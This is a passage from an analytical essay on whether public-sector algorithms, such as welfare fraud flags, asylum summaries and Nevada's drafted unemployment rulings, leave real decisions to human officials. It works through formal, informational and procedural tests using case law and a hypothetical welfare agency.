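For a tool like eCAT, the map needs to note what the official can't enter, because a list of outputs would leave that out. Neither "augmentative" nor "substitutive" fits the tool well. Examiners do form a judgment, so compulsory fields alone don't make eCAT substitutive. But if a claim could be approved only through reasoning that the examiner can't enter, whoever configured the screens has already decided that claim.

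### Whether every sorting step counts

One objection is that all this makes the category unworkable. Every office sorts its work, whether by postcode, surname or date of arrival, and every sort makes somebody wait. The welfare model scores every claim, including those it never flags. If each score were a decision that required a notice, reasons and a chance to object, the agency would send many letters about scores that had no effect, and the claimants whose money had stopped would be harder to find among the recipients. Agencies can also say, with some justification, that tools like eCAT merely organise the work of people who decide each case individually.

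Listing a step takes one line in a table and doesn't commit anyone to treating it as a legal decision. Only steps with serious consequences need a label, and *SCHUFA* offers a way to identify them. The output must significantly affect the person and play a determining role in what happens next. A flag that stops a payment therefore needs a label, but a score below the welfare agency's threshold doesn't, because it changes nothing for the claimant.

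Talbert proposes a narrower limit to identify software that may have to go through the public consultation US law requires for new rules. Use of the software must be mandatory in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, and the software must restrict lawful lines of reasoning across cases in a way that carries over into the official record. Small changes to screens or thresholds fall outside the limit unless they alter the available reasoning or materially shift outcomes. This limit would be too narrow for classifying algorithms as augmentative or substitutive, because a flag can stop a payment without restricting anyone's reasoning. But it shows that a legal test can cover some software design without covering all of it.

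Delay remains the hardest effect to filter. The order of an alphabetical queue hardly matters if staff read every file by Friday, but it matters a great deal if they never reach the names after M. Most queues fall in between. Two extra weeks may matter little to a tourist but a lot to parents hoping to arrive before a grandchild is born, and a model's sorting of files by complexity may not separate the two cases.

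## The formal test: who has the legal power to decide

The step after choosing which decision to classify is to find out who has the legal power to make it. The evidence is in documents, many of them public, so this is the easiest of the four tests and a sensible one to run first.

### Reading the documents

Four documents usually matter: the statute that confers the power, the delegation that passes it to staff, the internal manual, and the notice sent to the person. For each one, whoever is classifying the system should record who decides and copy the exact words. "The officer may suspend" gives the officer a choice, "the officer must suspend" doesn't, and "if the officer is satisfied" requires somebody to form a view. Where software applies the eligibility rules, its code matters too, although outsiders may have to go to court to get it, as campaigners did with BOSCO, the software the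 Spanish government uses to check eligibility for electricity discounts.

The documents can point to different people. The table compares the documents in *Pintarich*, the Australian case about a tax office's computer-generated letter, with a plausible set for the invented welfare agency.

| Document | Who decides at the tax office | Who decides at the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Commissioner of Taxation | An officer who is satisfied that the claimant has broken a condition |
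| Delegation | A Deputy Commissioner, in whose name an authorised officer could act | The five officials |
| Internal rules | A more senior officer for waivers above A$75,000, as the authorised officer understood them | The official, with the model as "decision support" |
| Notice | The Deputy Commissioner | The official named at the bottom |

Ian Celantano, the authorised officer in Hobart, had the legal power to waive all of Pintarich's interest. He thought he didn't, because of the A$75,000 limit, and the Federal Court of Australia accepted this belief as one reason why there had been no decision to waive. Someone who read only the letter would have wrongly identified the Deputy Commissioner as the decision-maker, because it carried the Deputy Commissioner's name, but there was no evidence that the Deputy Commissioner had considered the application.

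A statute legally overrides a manual, but staff are more likely to follow the manual. If the welfare statute gave officers a choice and the manual required them to suspend every flagged claim, the conflict would be good evidence that the model was substitutive.

### Whether a machine can have the power

A power that Parliament gives to a person doesn't automatically extend to that person's software. British officials routinely use ministers' powers under the *Carltona* doctrine, which treats a properly authorised official's decision as the minister's own. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) warned against assuming that the doctrine covers automated systems. A statutory power to delegate to a human doesn't necessarily permit "delegation" to a machine either. A public body should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power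 to use an automated system to make the decision.

Sales thought this might not be a significant issue where an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid. That gives agencies a good reason to describe their systems as aids.

Germany deals with the question by statute. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. (An administrative act is a binding ruling on an individual case. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a loosely worded condition holds.)

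*Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023) explains the reasoning behind Section 35a, in force since 2017. Critics had long argued that an administrative act requires an exercise of human will. Defenders of automation replied that officials exercise their will when they hand a procedure over to a machine. Section 35a follows the defenders' view where the law dictates the result. But the parliamentary committee that proposed it thought that using discretion or assessing the facts of a case individually requires human will in that particular case.

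Because automation requires a legal provision, lawmakers rather than the agency choose which procedures to automate. One reason for giving them the choice is that a change in the law may have to wait until programmers have rewritten the software, and lawmakers should decide whether that delay is acceptable. They have accepted it for broadcasting fees, where Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcasters issue fully automated notices, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

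The German distinction doesn't quite match the one between augmentative and substitutive algorithms. In partial automation, as Ludwigs and Velling describe it, an official establishes the facts and a machine applies the law to them. This falls outside section 35a because an official is involved, but if the facts are routine, the machine's output settles the case.

The five welfare officials are also hard to classify. Ludwigs and Velling consider a decision fully automated even if a human intervenes, as long as the intervention doesn't change its content, but not if the case is sent to an official for final handling. Clicking "confirm" without reading could fit either description.

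Section 35a seems stable. The *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, which the Bundestag passed on 21 May 2026, amends the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on electronic communication and several other matters but does not change section 35a. A German welfare agency would look first to a parallel provision in the social code.

Austria has started from the opposite rule. Its general procedure law requires a human to approve each official ruling, which prevents full automation, according to an explanatory note published by the Austrian Parliament. The government has a bill to change this. The Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026), the bill's impact assessment, gives 2026 as the year the change would take effect. Anyone classifying an Austrian system should therefore check which version of the law applied on the date of the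 decision.

### A human who can reject the result

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, took a different approach in 2019 in disputes over an education ministry algorithm that had posted some teachers to schools far from home. In April it accepted that software could handle such large, standardised procedures, as long as people could find out how the algorithm worked and judges could review it. In December it went further than German law and saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion.

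The December judgment added a principle of non-exclusivity, which the court derived partly from Article 22 of the GDPR. It requires the decision process to include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the automatic result. Italy's 2023 public contracts code later repeated the principle almost word for word, and the support-only rule in Law 132 of 2025 is consistent with it.

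The principle's weak point is the phrase "capable of". An official whose screen has a working "reject" button is capable of rejecting the result, even if they have never pressed it. The five welfare officials formally satisfy the principle because they can lift any suspension. A stricter reading would require officials to have enough time and information to use the button sensibly, but an agency's manual is unlikely to show whether its staff have either.

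### A conclusion in somebody's mind

The majority in *Pintarich* held that a decision requires a conclusion and an outward act, a test they took from an earlier migration case. Delegating the power to decide cannot supply the conclusion. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until 30 January 2015 to pay, but he had reached no conclusion on waiving the interest. The letter therefore communicated a real decision only on the payment date, even though it naturally read as covering the interest too.

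Justice Kerr accepted the formula as a description of what usually happens but not as a requirement. In dissent, he would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the public would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was doing his ordinary job, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him with an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. If such an officer could later disown the letter, people could not rely on what agencies tell them. Kerr also doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare, because human and automated work increasingly depend on each other.

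The majority's test, whether any official reached a conclusion, is more useful for choosing a label, but Kerr's approach protects the public better. On the majority's view, the tax office was not bound by its apparent promise because nobody there had thought about it, so an agency can benefit from its own inattention.

Huggins argues in *Addressing Disconnection* that *Pintarich* exposes a gap between law and practice, because the legal idea of a decision assumes a human mental process while automated decisions often involve little human input. Gaps like this could limit people's options for judicial review. However, the majority in *Pintarich* treated whether a court can review a decision as a largely separate matter, so a claimant might still be able to challenge an automated suspension.

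The judges also discussed a case that complicates the requirement for a mental process. Two organisations had applied to the Shire of Broome to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. A Western Australian court held that by granting one application the Shire had also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had considered refusing it. The majority in *Pintarich* distinguished the case because it depended on a particular review statute and on applications that could not both succeed. The case may matter more where an algorithm ranks people for scarce homes, since giving a home to one person can mean refusing it to another.

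Parliament can override the majority's ruling for a particular power by letting a computer program decide. Kerr's example was section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011. Under a provision like that, no official needs to reach a conclusion, so the system can count as substitutive under the formal test without further evidence.

### Reasoning that a judge must do

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT in judgment T-323 of 2024. The judge, in Cartagena, had upheld an order exempting an autistic child's family from certain healthcare charges. The judge put legal questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in the ruling.

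The Constitutional Court held that AI may assist judges but may not replace their reasoning when they interpret the law, weigh evidence or decide a case. It found no breach of due process because the judge had reached and justified a decision before consulting ChatGPT. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to produce guidance, which the council adopted in December 2024.

This rule concerns courts, where independence and reasoned judgment are part of the judge's role, so it doesn't automatically govern a benefits agency. Its reasoning is still useful because it treats the order of events as evidence of who made the decision. A judge who decides first and consults a chatbot afterwards has not handed over the decision. But a written ruling is weak evidence of that order, because a judge could read the chatbot's answer first and then write reasons that appear before it in the ruling.

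At the welfare agency, the flag always comes before the official's review and is the reason for it, so the agency can't use the Colombian judge's defence. The official could still judge the claim independently.

### A score that must not determine the sentence

Eric Loomis, the defendant in the 2016 Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk. The trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to prison.

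The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but attached conditions to future use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, for example that the scores rest on data about groups and that the company keeps its method secret. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges could "consider" COMPAS but not "rely on" it.

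To check whether a score determined a sentence, we would need to know what the judge would have done without it. Let *x* stand for everything else about the case, *s* for the score, and *D*(*x*, *s*) for the sentence. The score made a difference if

*D*(*x*, high) ≠ *D*(*x*, low).

Only the decision made with the algorithm can be observed, not the one that would have been made without it. At a later hearing, the trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, but people are poor at identifying what influenced them, and this judge was defending an earlier decision.

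Written reasons don't settle the matter either. Most serious cases contain enough facts to justify a range of sentences, so a judge can nearly always list factors other than the score that support the chosen sentence. The score may still have affected how heavily the judge weighed those factors.

Even a perfect answer to the hypothetical question would leave a problem of definition. A judge who weighs ten factors carefully might add six months because of the score. The score changed the sentence, but the augmentative label still fits because the judge formed the judgment. Another judge might follow every high score without reading the file, and happen to impose the sentence that the file deserved. The score did not change that result, but the substitutive label fits because the score replaced the judge's judgment. The inequality suggests the opposite label in each case.

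### What a pass can and can't show

A claimant can apply much of the formal test without the agency's logs, though getting the manuals and delegations may require a disclosure request. Two lawyers reading the same documents should usually agree on who has the power to decide, and an agency can predict the result before buying the software.

The trouble is that an agency can pass by adding a signature line. Suppose it has been suspending payments with no official involved, and a lawyer points out that the statute requires an officer. The agency authorises five officials, adds "approved by" to the form and changes nothing else. It now passes the formal test, even if all five approve every flag unread. (A Canadian department would gain less from this, because the federal directive covers systems that only support a decision.)

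Failing the formal test is much more informative than passing it. If the statute, delegation and manual give no official a role at a decision point, an official's judgment is very unlikely to settle the case there. The main exception is when staff check the results informally, but a claimant can't count on a check that nobody has a duty to carry out.

To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose the test is applied to 100 augmentative systems and 100 substitutive ones. All the augmentative systems pass, and so do 80 of the substitutive ones, because their agencies have added a signature line. Of the 180 systems that pass, 100 are augmentative, or about 56%, which is only slightly above the original 50%. All 20 that fail are substitutive.

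Judges recognise that a decision can be improperly delegated even when the right person formally makes it. Sales mentions a British case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. Officials may take advice, including an algorithm's, if the adviser doesn't dictate the result. Sales suggests that using an automated system could be lawful where a human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, the authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data. Documents can establish that the decision-maker had the authority, but not that they met the other conditions.

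### The welfare agency's result

The welfare agency passes the formal test for the decision to confirm or lift a suspension. The statute gives the power to an officer, the delegation covers the five officials, the manual leaves the choice to them, and the letter carries the name of the official who handled the claim. Sales's examples of AI used only as an aid include a triage system that raises "red flags" for detailed human consideration. The agency could fairly quote this in its defence if it could also show that its officials gave detailed consideration.

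The earlier step, when a flag stops the payment, fails the formal test because no official has acted yet. The agency therefore needs separate legal authority to stop the payment. It could ask the legislature to authorize an automatic temporary hold, or keep paying until an official confirms the flag.

If it chose the second option, both steps would pass. The officials would still have 60 flags a day, and the documents would look the same whether the officials studied every claim or none.

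## The informational test: what the official knows beyond the output

Documents can show that an official may reject an algorithm's output, but not whether the official knows anything that would justify rejecting it. The informational test looks at what the official can see when deciding. It asks three questions:

1. Does the official see evidence that the model did not use?
2. Does the official know which factors drove the output?
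3. Can the official judge when the output is likely to be wrong?

Whoever is classifying the system should list everything an official can open for one case and compare it with the data the model uses. An official who rereads a payslip the model has already processed may catch a typing error, but a letter from the claimant explaining the payslip gives the official information the model didn't have.

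Officials who see only a score of 0.83 don't know what to check. If they also know that one factor was "Income rose in March", they can check the March payslip. But to judge when the output is likely to be wrong, they need to know which sorts of case the model gets wrong and how often.

Independent evidence matters most because it lets an official judge a claim from scratch, even without an explanation of the output. Canadian visa officers, for example, work from the whole file without seeing the triage rules. An official who has an explanation but no file can only decide whether the explanation sounds plausible.

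### Why nobody can check a bare score

If the five welfare officials see only that the model has flagged a claim, they have no reason to treat one flagged claim differently from another.

Suppose also that 600 of the 6,000 monthly flags are mistaken. If the officials confirm everything, 600 people wrongly lose their payments. If they try to be independent and lift 1,000 suspensions at random, they will lift, on average, 100 mistaken ones and 900 correct ones. That leaves 500 people wrongly suspended and 900 wrongly paid, so total mistakes rise from 600 to 1,400.

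More generally, if a share *e* of flags is mistaken and the officials lift a share *q* at random, the share of wrong outcomes is

*e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)*q* = *e* + *q*(1 − 2*e*).

This rises with *q* whenever *e* is below one half. If the model is right more often than not and both kinds of mistake matter equally, officials who see only the flag do best by confirming every suspension. Rubber-stamping is a sensible response to having no other information, and telling staff to think for themselves won't help. If wrongly stopping a payment is much worse than wrongly continuing one, the officials might do better to lift every suspension, but they would still be treating all claims the same way.

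A numerical score is slightly more useful than a flag because officials could confirm the flags on claims that score above 0.9 and lift the others, but this only moves the model's threshold.

### Reasons that officials need from one another

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that the people running a decision system need explanations as well as the people it affects. Debates about explaining algorithms have mostly concerned the affected people. In large systems, agenda setters choose the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to particular cases. In the welfare case, these are the legislature, the team that built the model and set its threshold, and the five officials.

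Strandburg calls the reasons that pass between these groups "explanatory flows." The groups use them to coordinate and hold one another to account. A machine-learning tool that nobody can interpret obstructs all of these flows.

Suppose the model flags a fruit picker whose income jumps every summer. If a written rule had caused the flag, an official could read the rule, see that it was meant to catch undeclared jobs, and report that it also catches seasonal workers. With an unexplained flag, the official can lift the suspension but can't tell the model's builders what went wrong. The builders may be skilled statisticians who know very little about fruit picking. Strandburg expects this kind of difficulty between data scientists and subject experts, and adds that opaque tools make it harder to assess whether criteria will work in unusual cases.

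Agencies can still explain much about an opaque model's design, function and use, so Strandburg doesn't conclude that they should avoid every such model. The welfare agency could tell its officials that the training data included few farm workers. The officials would then know to be careful with the fruit picker's claim, even if nobody could say why the model had flagged it.

### Two Dutch benefits systems

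In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for manual review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewing official received no information about why an application had scored as high-risk. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who didn't know this couldn't discount the score or object to the factor.

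The officials could examine an application and ask parents for documents, so they had some evidence of their own. But a high score with no reason attached encourages officials to look for any fault in the file, and most files contain some. The model was one cause of the scandal, and another was that the authority made parents repay large sums over small mistakes.

Avola, a tool that caseworkers in one Dutch city use to assess eligibility for welfare, is easier to explain. It is a business rule engine, which applies written rules, in this case the law on who qualifies. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the tool's entry in the city's public algorithm register. According to the entry, caseworkers have discretion over final eligibility decisions. The entry also covers the datasets and legal articles that Avola uses.

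The statement about discretion is evidence for the formal test. The lists are more useful here because they let an outsider work out what information a caseworker might have that Avola lacks. A caseworker could also trace a result to a legal article and check it against the applicant's papers, but only if the screen shows which rule produced the result. A general statement about discretion doesn't establish whether the screen shows this.

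De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the city, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices to map the system. They identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including people's inability to contest wrongful decisions. But the municipal staff the researchers describe managed or governed the tool rather than deciding claims, so somebody still needs to ask the caseworkers what they see.

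### Evidence that has passed through a model

An official can have plenty to read but little information independent of the tool's output. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The summary doesn't recommend an outcome, so the department can truthfully say that the tool doesn't decide claims. But if the model leaves out a threat that the claimant described, an official can't tell from the summary that it is missing.

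The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots of the Asylum Case Summarisation tool in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers had summaries and 15 did not; in the second, 45 did and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies an average review time of about 49 minutes instead of 72.

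Before the pilot cases went ahead, technical specialists read every summary and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then found decisions of similar quality in both groups. This is reassuring about summaries a specialist has checked, but it doesn't show what happens when a bad one reaches an official. The department also picked offices that were available and relied on staff to report their own times. It reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the user survey, which had 26 usable responses, it represents about six people.

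The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. A companion tool that searches policy information about claimants' home countries does give references, and its designers expected officials to open the full policy document.

The summarisation tool came into use across asylum casework in April 2026. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) objects that caseworkers don't have to check the tool's output against the original. Both statements can be true, since an official can read a transcript and a summary without comparing them.

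Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because people often read a long document faster once they know its outline, and some pilot users described the summary as a refresher.

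Many officials may also have heard the claimant in person. In a July 2025 survey included in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 73% of 252 decision-makers said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer presumably also decides the claim. Such an official remembers the interview, and that memory is evidence no model has filtered. However, 42% of decision-makers were leaving each year, so some claims probably pass to people who never met the claimant.

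Checks since the rollout have had worse results than the pilot. Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first review, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries again and failed 30, about 15% of the whole sample.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because missing information was a reason to remove a summary in the pilot. Under the department's marking rule for live summaries, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it omits the most important facts, but a bad score on that alone doesn't make it fail. The share of live summaries with serious omissions could therefore be higher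 than the failure rate suggests.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* complains that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage rests on an estimate of about 70,000 cases, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries they checked at random, that is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points. The complaint is stronger if we treat checking as a safeguard, since nearly every official receives a summary that no specialist has read.

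Officials probably do not catch the bad summaries themselves. According to Illingworth, the inbox for reporting problems received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 1,500 unfit ones. Officials may have noticed many of these without reporting them, but seven reports are little evidence that they can tell when a summary is wrong.

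The claimant would be much better at spotting an omission, but Alsherif and Deen report that claimants can't see or correct the summaries and that the Home Office doesn't tell them it uses AI.

It is also unclear whether the tool has made the asylum system faster. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. This is weak evidence against the tool, because the backlog had already shrunk and staff turnover was high. In October 2026, the borders inspectorate was considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office maintained that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information.

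On these facts, the asylum tool partly passes the test. Officials can open the transcript, but they can't easily trace a statement in the summary back to it, and they have little help in recognising a bad summary. The test should also cover software that the agency hasn't approved. Tuckett reports evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, though managers said they had dealt with these cases.

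### When explanations increase misplaced trust

Giving officials more information about an output can make them trust it too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that people who could see how a simple apartment-pricing model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

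Other evidence is more encouraging. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites research on interfaces that try to reduce overreliance by prompting people to think about a recommendation. One cited study, Vasconcelos et al. (2023), used maze puzzles and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check.

None of these experiments tested benefits officials, who have more training than the participants and far more cases to decide. Still, the experiments support distinguishing information an official can check, such as "The employer reported £400 more than the claimant did", from information that mostly gives the official a reason to agree, such as "This claim resembles past fraud". Knowing the factors should therefore count for little unless the official can compare them with evidence. The experiments give no reason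 to withhold the file.

### Applying the test to the welfare agency

The five officials can open each claimant's file, which contains payslips, letters and notes of phone calls. The model uses the income figures but not the letters or notes, so the officials have access to evidence that the model did not use. The procedural test covers whether they have time to read it.

The agency doesn't tell officials why the model flagged a claim or give them figures on which kinds of claim it gets wrong, so the result of the informational test is partial.

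The missing reasons matter most when a file looks fine. An official who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the flag is a mistake or the model used something outside the file, such as a match with another agency's records. Lifting the suspension then feels risky, and a cautious official may confirm it despite having read every page. If the agency listed the two or three facts behind each flag and their sources, the official could check them and would have a better reason to lift the suspension.

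## The procedural test: whether the official can depart from the output

An official who can open a claimant's file still needs time to read it and permission to act on it. The procedural test therefore covers working conditions, and most of the evidence comes from rotas, manuals, the software's screens and staff. The table shows what to check, with answers for the welfare agency.

| What to check | At the welfare agency |
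|---|---|
| How long does the official have for each case? | 7.5 minutes on average |
| Can the official reject the output alone? | Yes |
| What does rejecting it cost the official? | A written explanation, which confirming doesn't require |
| Does training prepare the official to question the output? | It covers benefit law but not the model's mistakes |
| What happens if the official does nothing? | The payment stays stopped |

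The default matters because it determines who benefits when a heavy workload delays review. At this agency, payments stay suspended while an official puts off a difficult file, so the model's output stands. If payments continued until an official confirmed the flag, the same delay would favour the claimant, and managers would have more reason to hire enough staff.

### Seven and a half minutes a file

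The 6,000 flags come to 60 per official per day over the month's 20 working days. That leaves 7.5 minutes per file in a 450-minute working day.

Reading a file in full takes 25 minutes, so an official could finish 18 a day. At that rate, the team would finish 1,800 a month and leave 4,200 unread. The agency would need 17 officials to read all 6,000, or it could raise the model's threshold so that the model flagged only 1,800 claims a month.

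But not every flag needs a full reading. Suppose an official spends two minutes on each of the day's 60 files and then finishes reading the doubtful ones, which takes another 23 minutes each. The first look takes 120 minutes, and the remaining 330 are enough to finish 14 files. If 10% of flags are mistaken, as in the earlier example, about six of the 60 will be. The arrangement could work if a two-minute look reliably picks out those six, but the official will probably miss a mistake if the evidence is in a letter near the back of the file.

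The time spent rejecting the output comes out of the same 450 minutes. If each written explanation takes ten minutes, an official who lifts six suspensions spends an hour on explanations and has 6.5 minutes to read each file, compared with 7.5 for a colleague who lifts none. If their manager counts only finished files, the more careful official will look slower.

### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are essentially automated but include a person as a rubber stamp. In a self-driving car, for example, a driver can take 30 to 40 seconds to resume adequate control, so a driver who gets five seconds' warning can do little to intervene but still takes the blame.

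Another example is police searches of airline passengers. An algorithm uses booking records and other data to pick out possible criminals, and officers can in theory ignore its suggestions. Wagner thinks they very rarely do, partly because the police also use the searches to test and adjust the algorithm, and skipping one would spoil the test. The evidence is fairly thin, since it includes conversations with people who know the systems but no count of ignored suggestions.

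Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, which also describe what meaningful human agency requires.

| Criterion | What points to quasi-automation |
|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task |
| Qualification | The person is poorly qualified for it |
| Liability | The person carries heavy legal liability if the system fails |
| Support | The person gets little psychological or other support for demanding work |
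| Adaption | The person has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve the person |
| Information | The person can't see everything relevant |
| Agency | The person lacks authority to change the decision, or rarely changes one |

Responsibility often makes people careful, but the liability criterion reflects Wagner's point that an organisation may have put the person there to absorb liability when the system fails. The welfare officials could easily end up absorbing that liability, since their names appear on the suspension letters.

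The agency criterion needs more caution, because even conscientious officials will rarely override a model that is rarely wrong. The override rate is better treated as a separate, empirical question. Wagner also gives no weights or cut-offs, so two people could apply the list to the same office and disagree.

The welfare agency's officials have the authority to lift any suspension, but they have time to read fewer than a third of the files in full. For most claims, then, the agency fails the procedural test unless it can show that a brief review is enough.

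### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

Wagner wanted the rules on full automation to cover quasi-automation too. In UK law, the safeguards in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* similarly apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", even if a person nominally took part. The Data Protection Act 2018 now contains the same test for law-enforcement data, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

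The 2025 Act also changed the consequences of the test. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An agency can now usually make decisions without meaningful human involvement if it provides those safeguards. The new rules don't apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

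The UK regulator, the ICO, published its latest draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. According to Inside Privacy, the draft's criteria for human involvement include a reviewer with the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because designers finish their work before any decision is made.

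The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the regulator's most direct definition of the phrase. Somebody must have the "authority, discretion and competence" to change the decision and be able to really influence it "before it is applied". A token gesture or rubber stamp is not enough.

The welfare agency's first suspension fails the "before it is applied" requirement because it takes effect before any official sees it. Officials have authority and discretion over the later decision to confirm or lift the suspension, but it is doubtful that they have real influence over the sixtieth file of the day. The ICO's wording, however, sets no minimum review time.

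In 2019 the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). It also warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. This rule is better than Wagner's agency criterion because a reviewer who agrees for good reasons can still pass.

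A Dutch case suggests what a court may look for. Uber had dismissed drivers after its software signalled possible fraud, and argued that its risk team had investigated the signals. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than a "symbolic act", according to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). The reviewers had not examined all the relevant information, the drivers could not give their side, and Uber had not shown that the reviewers had the necessary knowledge or training. The ruling does not bind UK courts, but an agency could check its own review process for these three failings.

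### Nevada's drafted rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling within 30 days. In 2024 the state's employment department, DETR, hired Google to supply a tool that drafts the ruling from the transcript and documents. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the referee signs and issues the draft if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, in which case the department investigates the discrepancy.

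In March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A later opinion piece by Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, treats the tool as launched (The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*), but it is weak evidence of how the tool is working. The department's 2025 award entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, claimed that the tool reduced turnaround times by up to 75%. That figure can hardly describe live appeals if the department was still testing the tool in March 2026.

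On paper, referees are much better placed than the welfare officials to depart from the output. A referee must sign every ruling, and referees have presumably heard the evidence themselves. They also get more time. The tool takes about five minutes, and a department spokesperson expected review to add 10 to 30 more. Without the tool, the process takes from 10 minutes to several hours.

The tool might save no time on a simple appeal, but a referee would finish one that used to take three hours in about 35 minutes. Little is lost if most of the saved time was spent typing, but a quick review may not replace the thinking of a referee who worked out the law and weighed the testimony while writing. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the hoped-for savings require a "very cursory" review. This seems too strong, since drafting does take time, but it is a reasonable worry about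 the hardest appeals.

Investigating disagreements between referees and the tool could reveal more faults like those found in testing, when it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The department says it has fixed both problems. But a referee who disagrees has to rewrite the ruling and then becomes part of an inquiry, whereas signing the draft finishes the case. Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will be seen as a bottleneck. Nobody seems to have shown that this has happened, and the risk depends largely on whether the department investigates the tool or the referee.

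Investigating only disagreements also misses the wrong drafts that referees sign. Google's contract required state workers to judge nine out of ten decisions correct. That measure makes sense for old appeals, where testers can compare the draft with a ruling written without the tool. In live use, the apparent accuracy would rise if referees became careless. The department could avoid this by having a second referee decide a random sample of signed cases without seeing the draft. These checks matter because, according to a Nevada Legal Services attorney, a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. An invented fact in a signed decision may therefore be very hard to remove.

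### Accepting and rejecting enforcement recommendations

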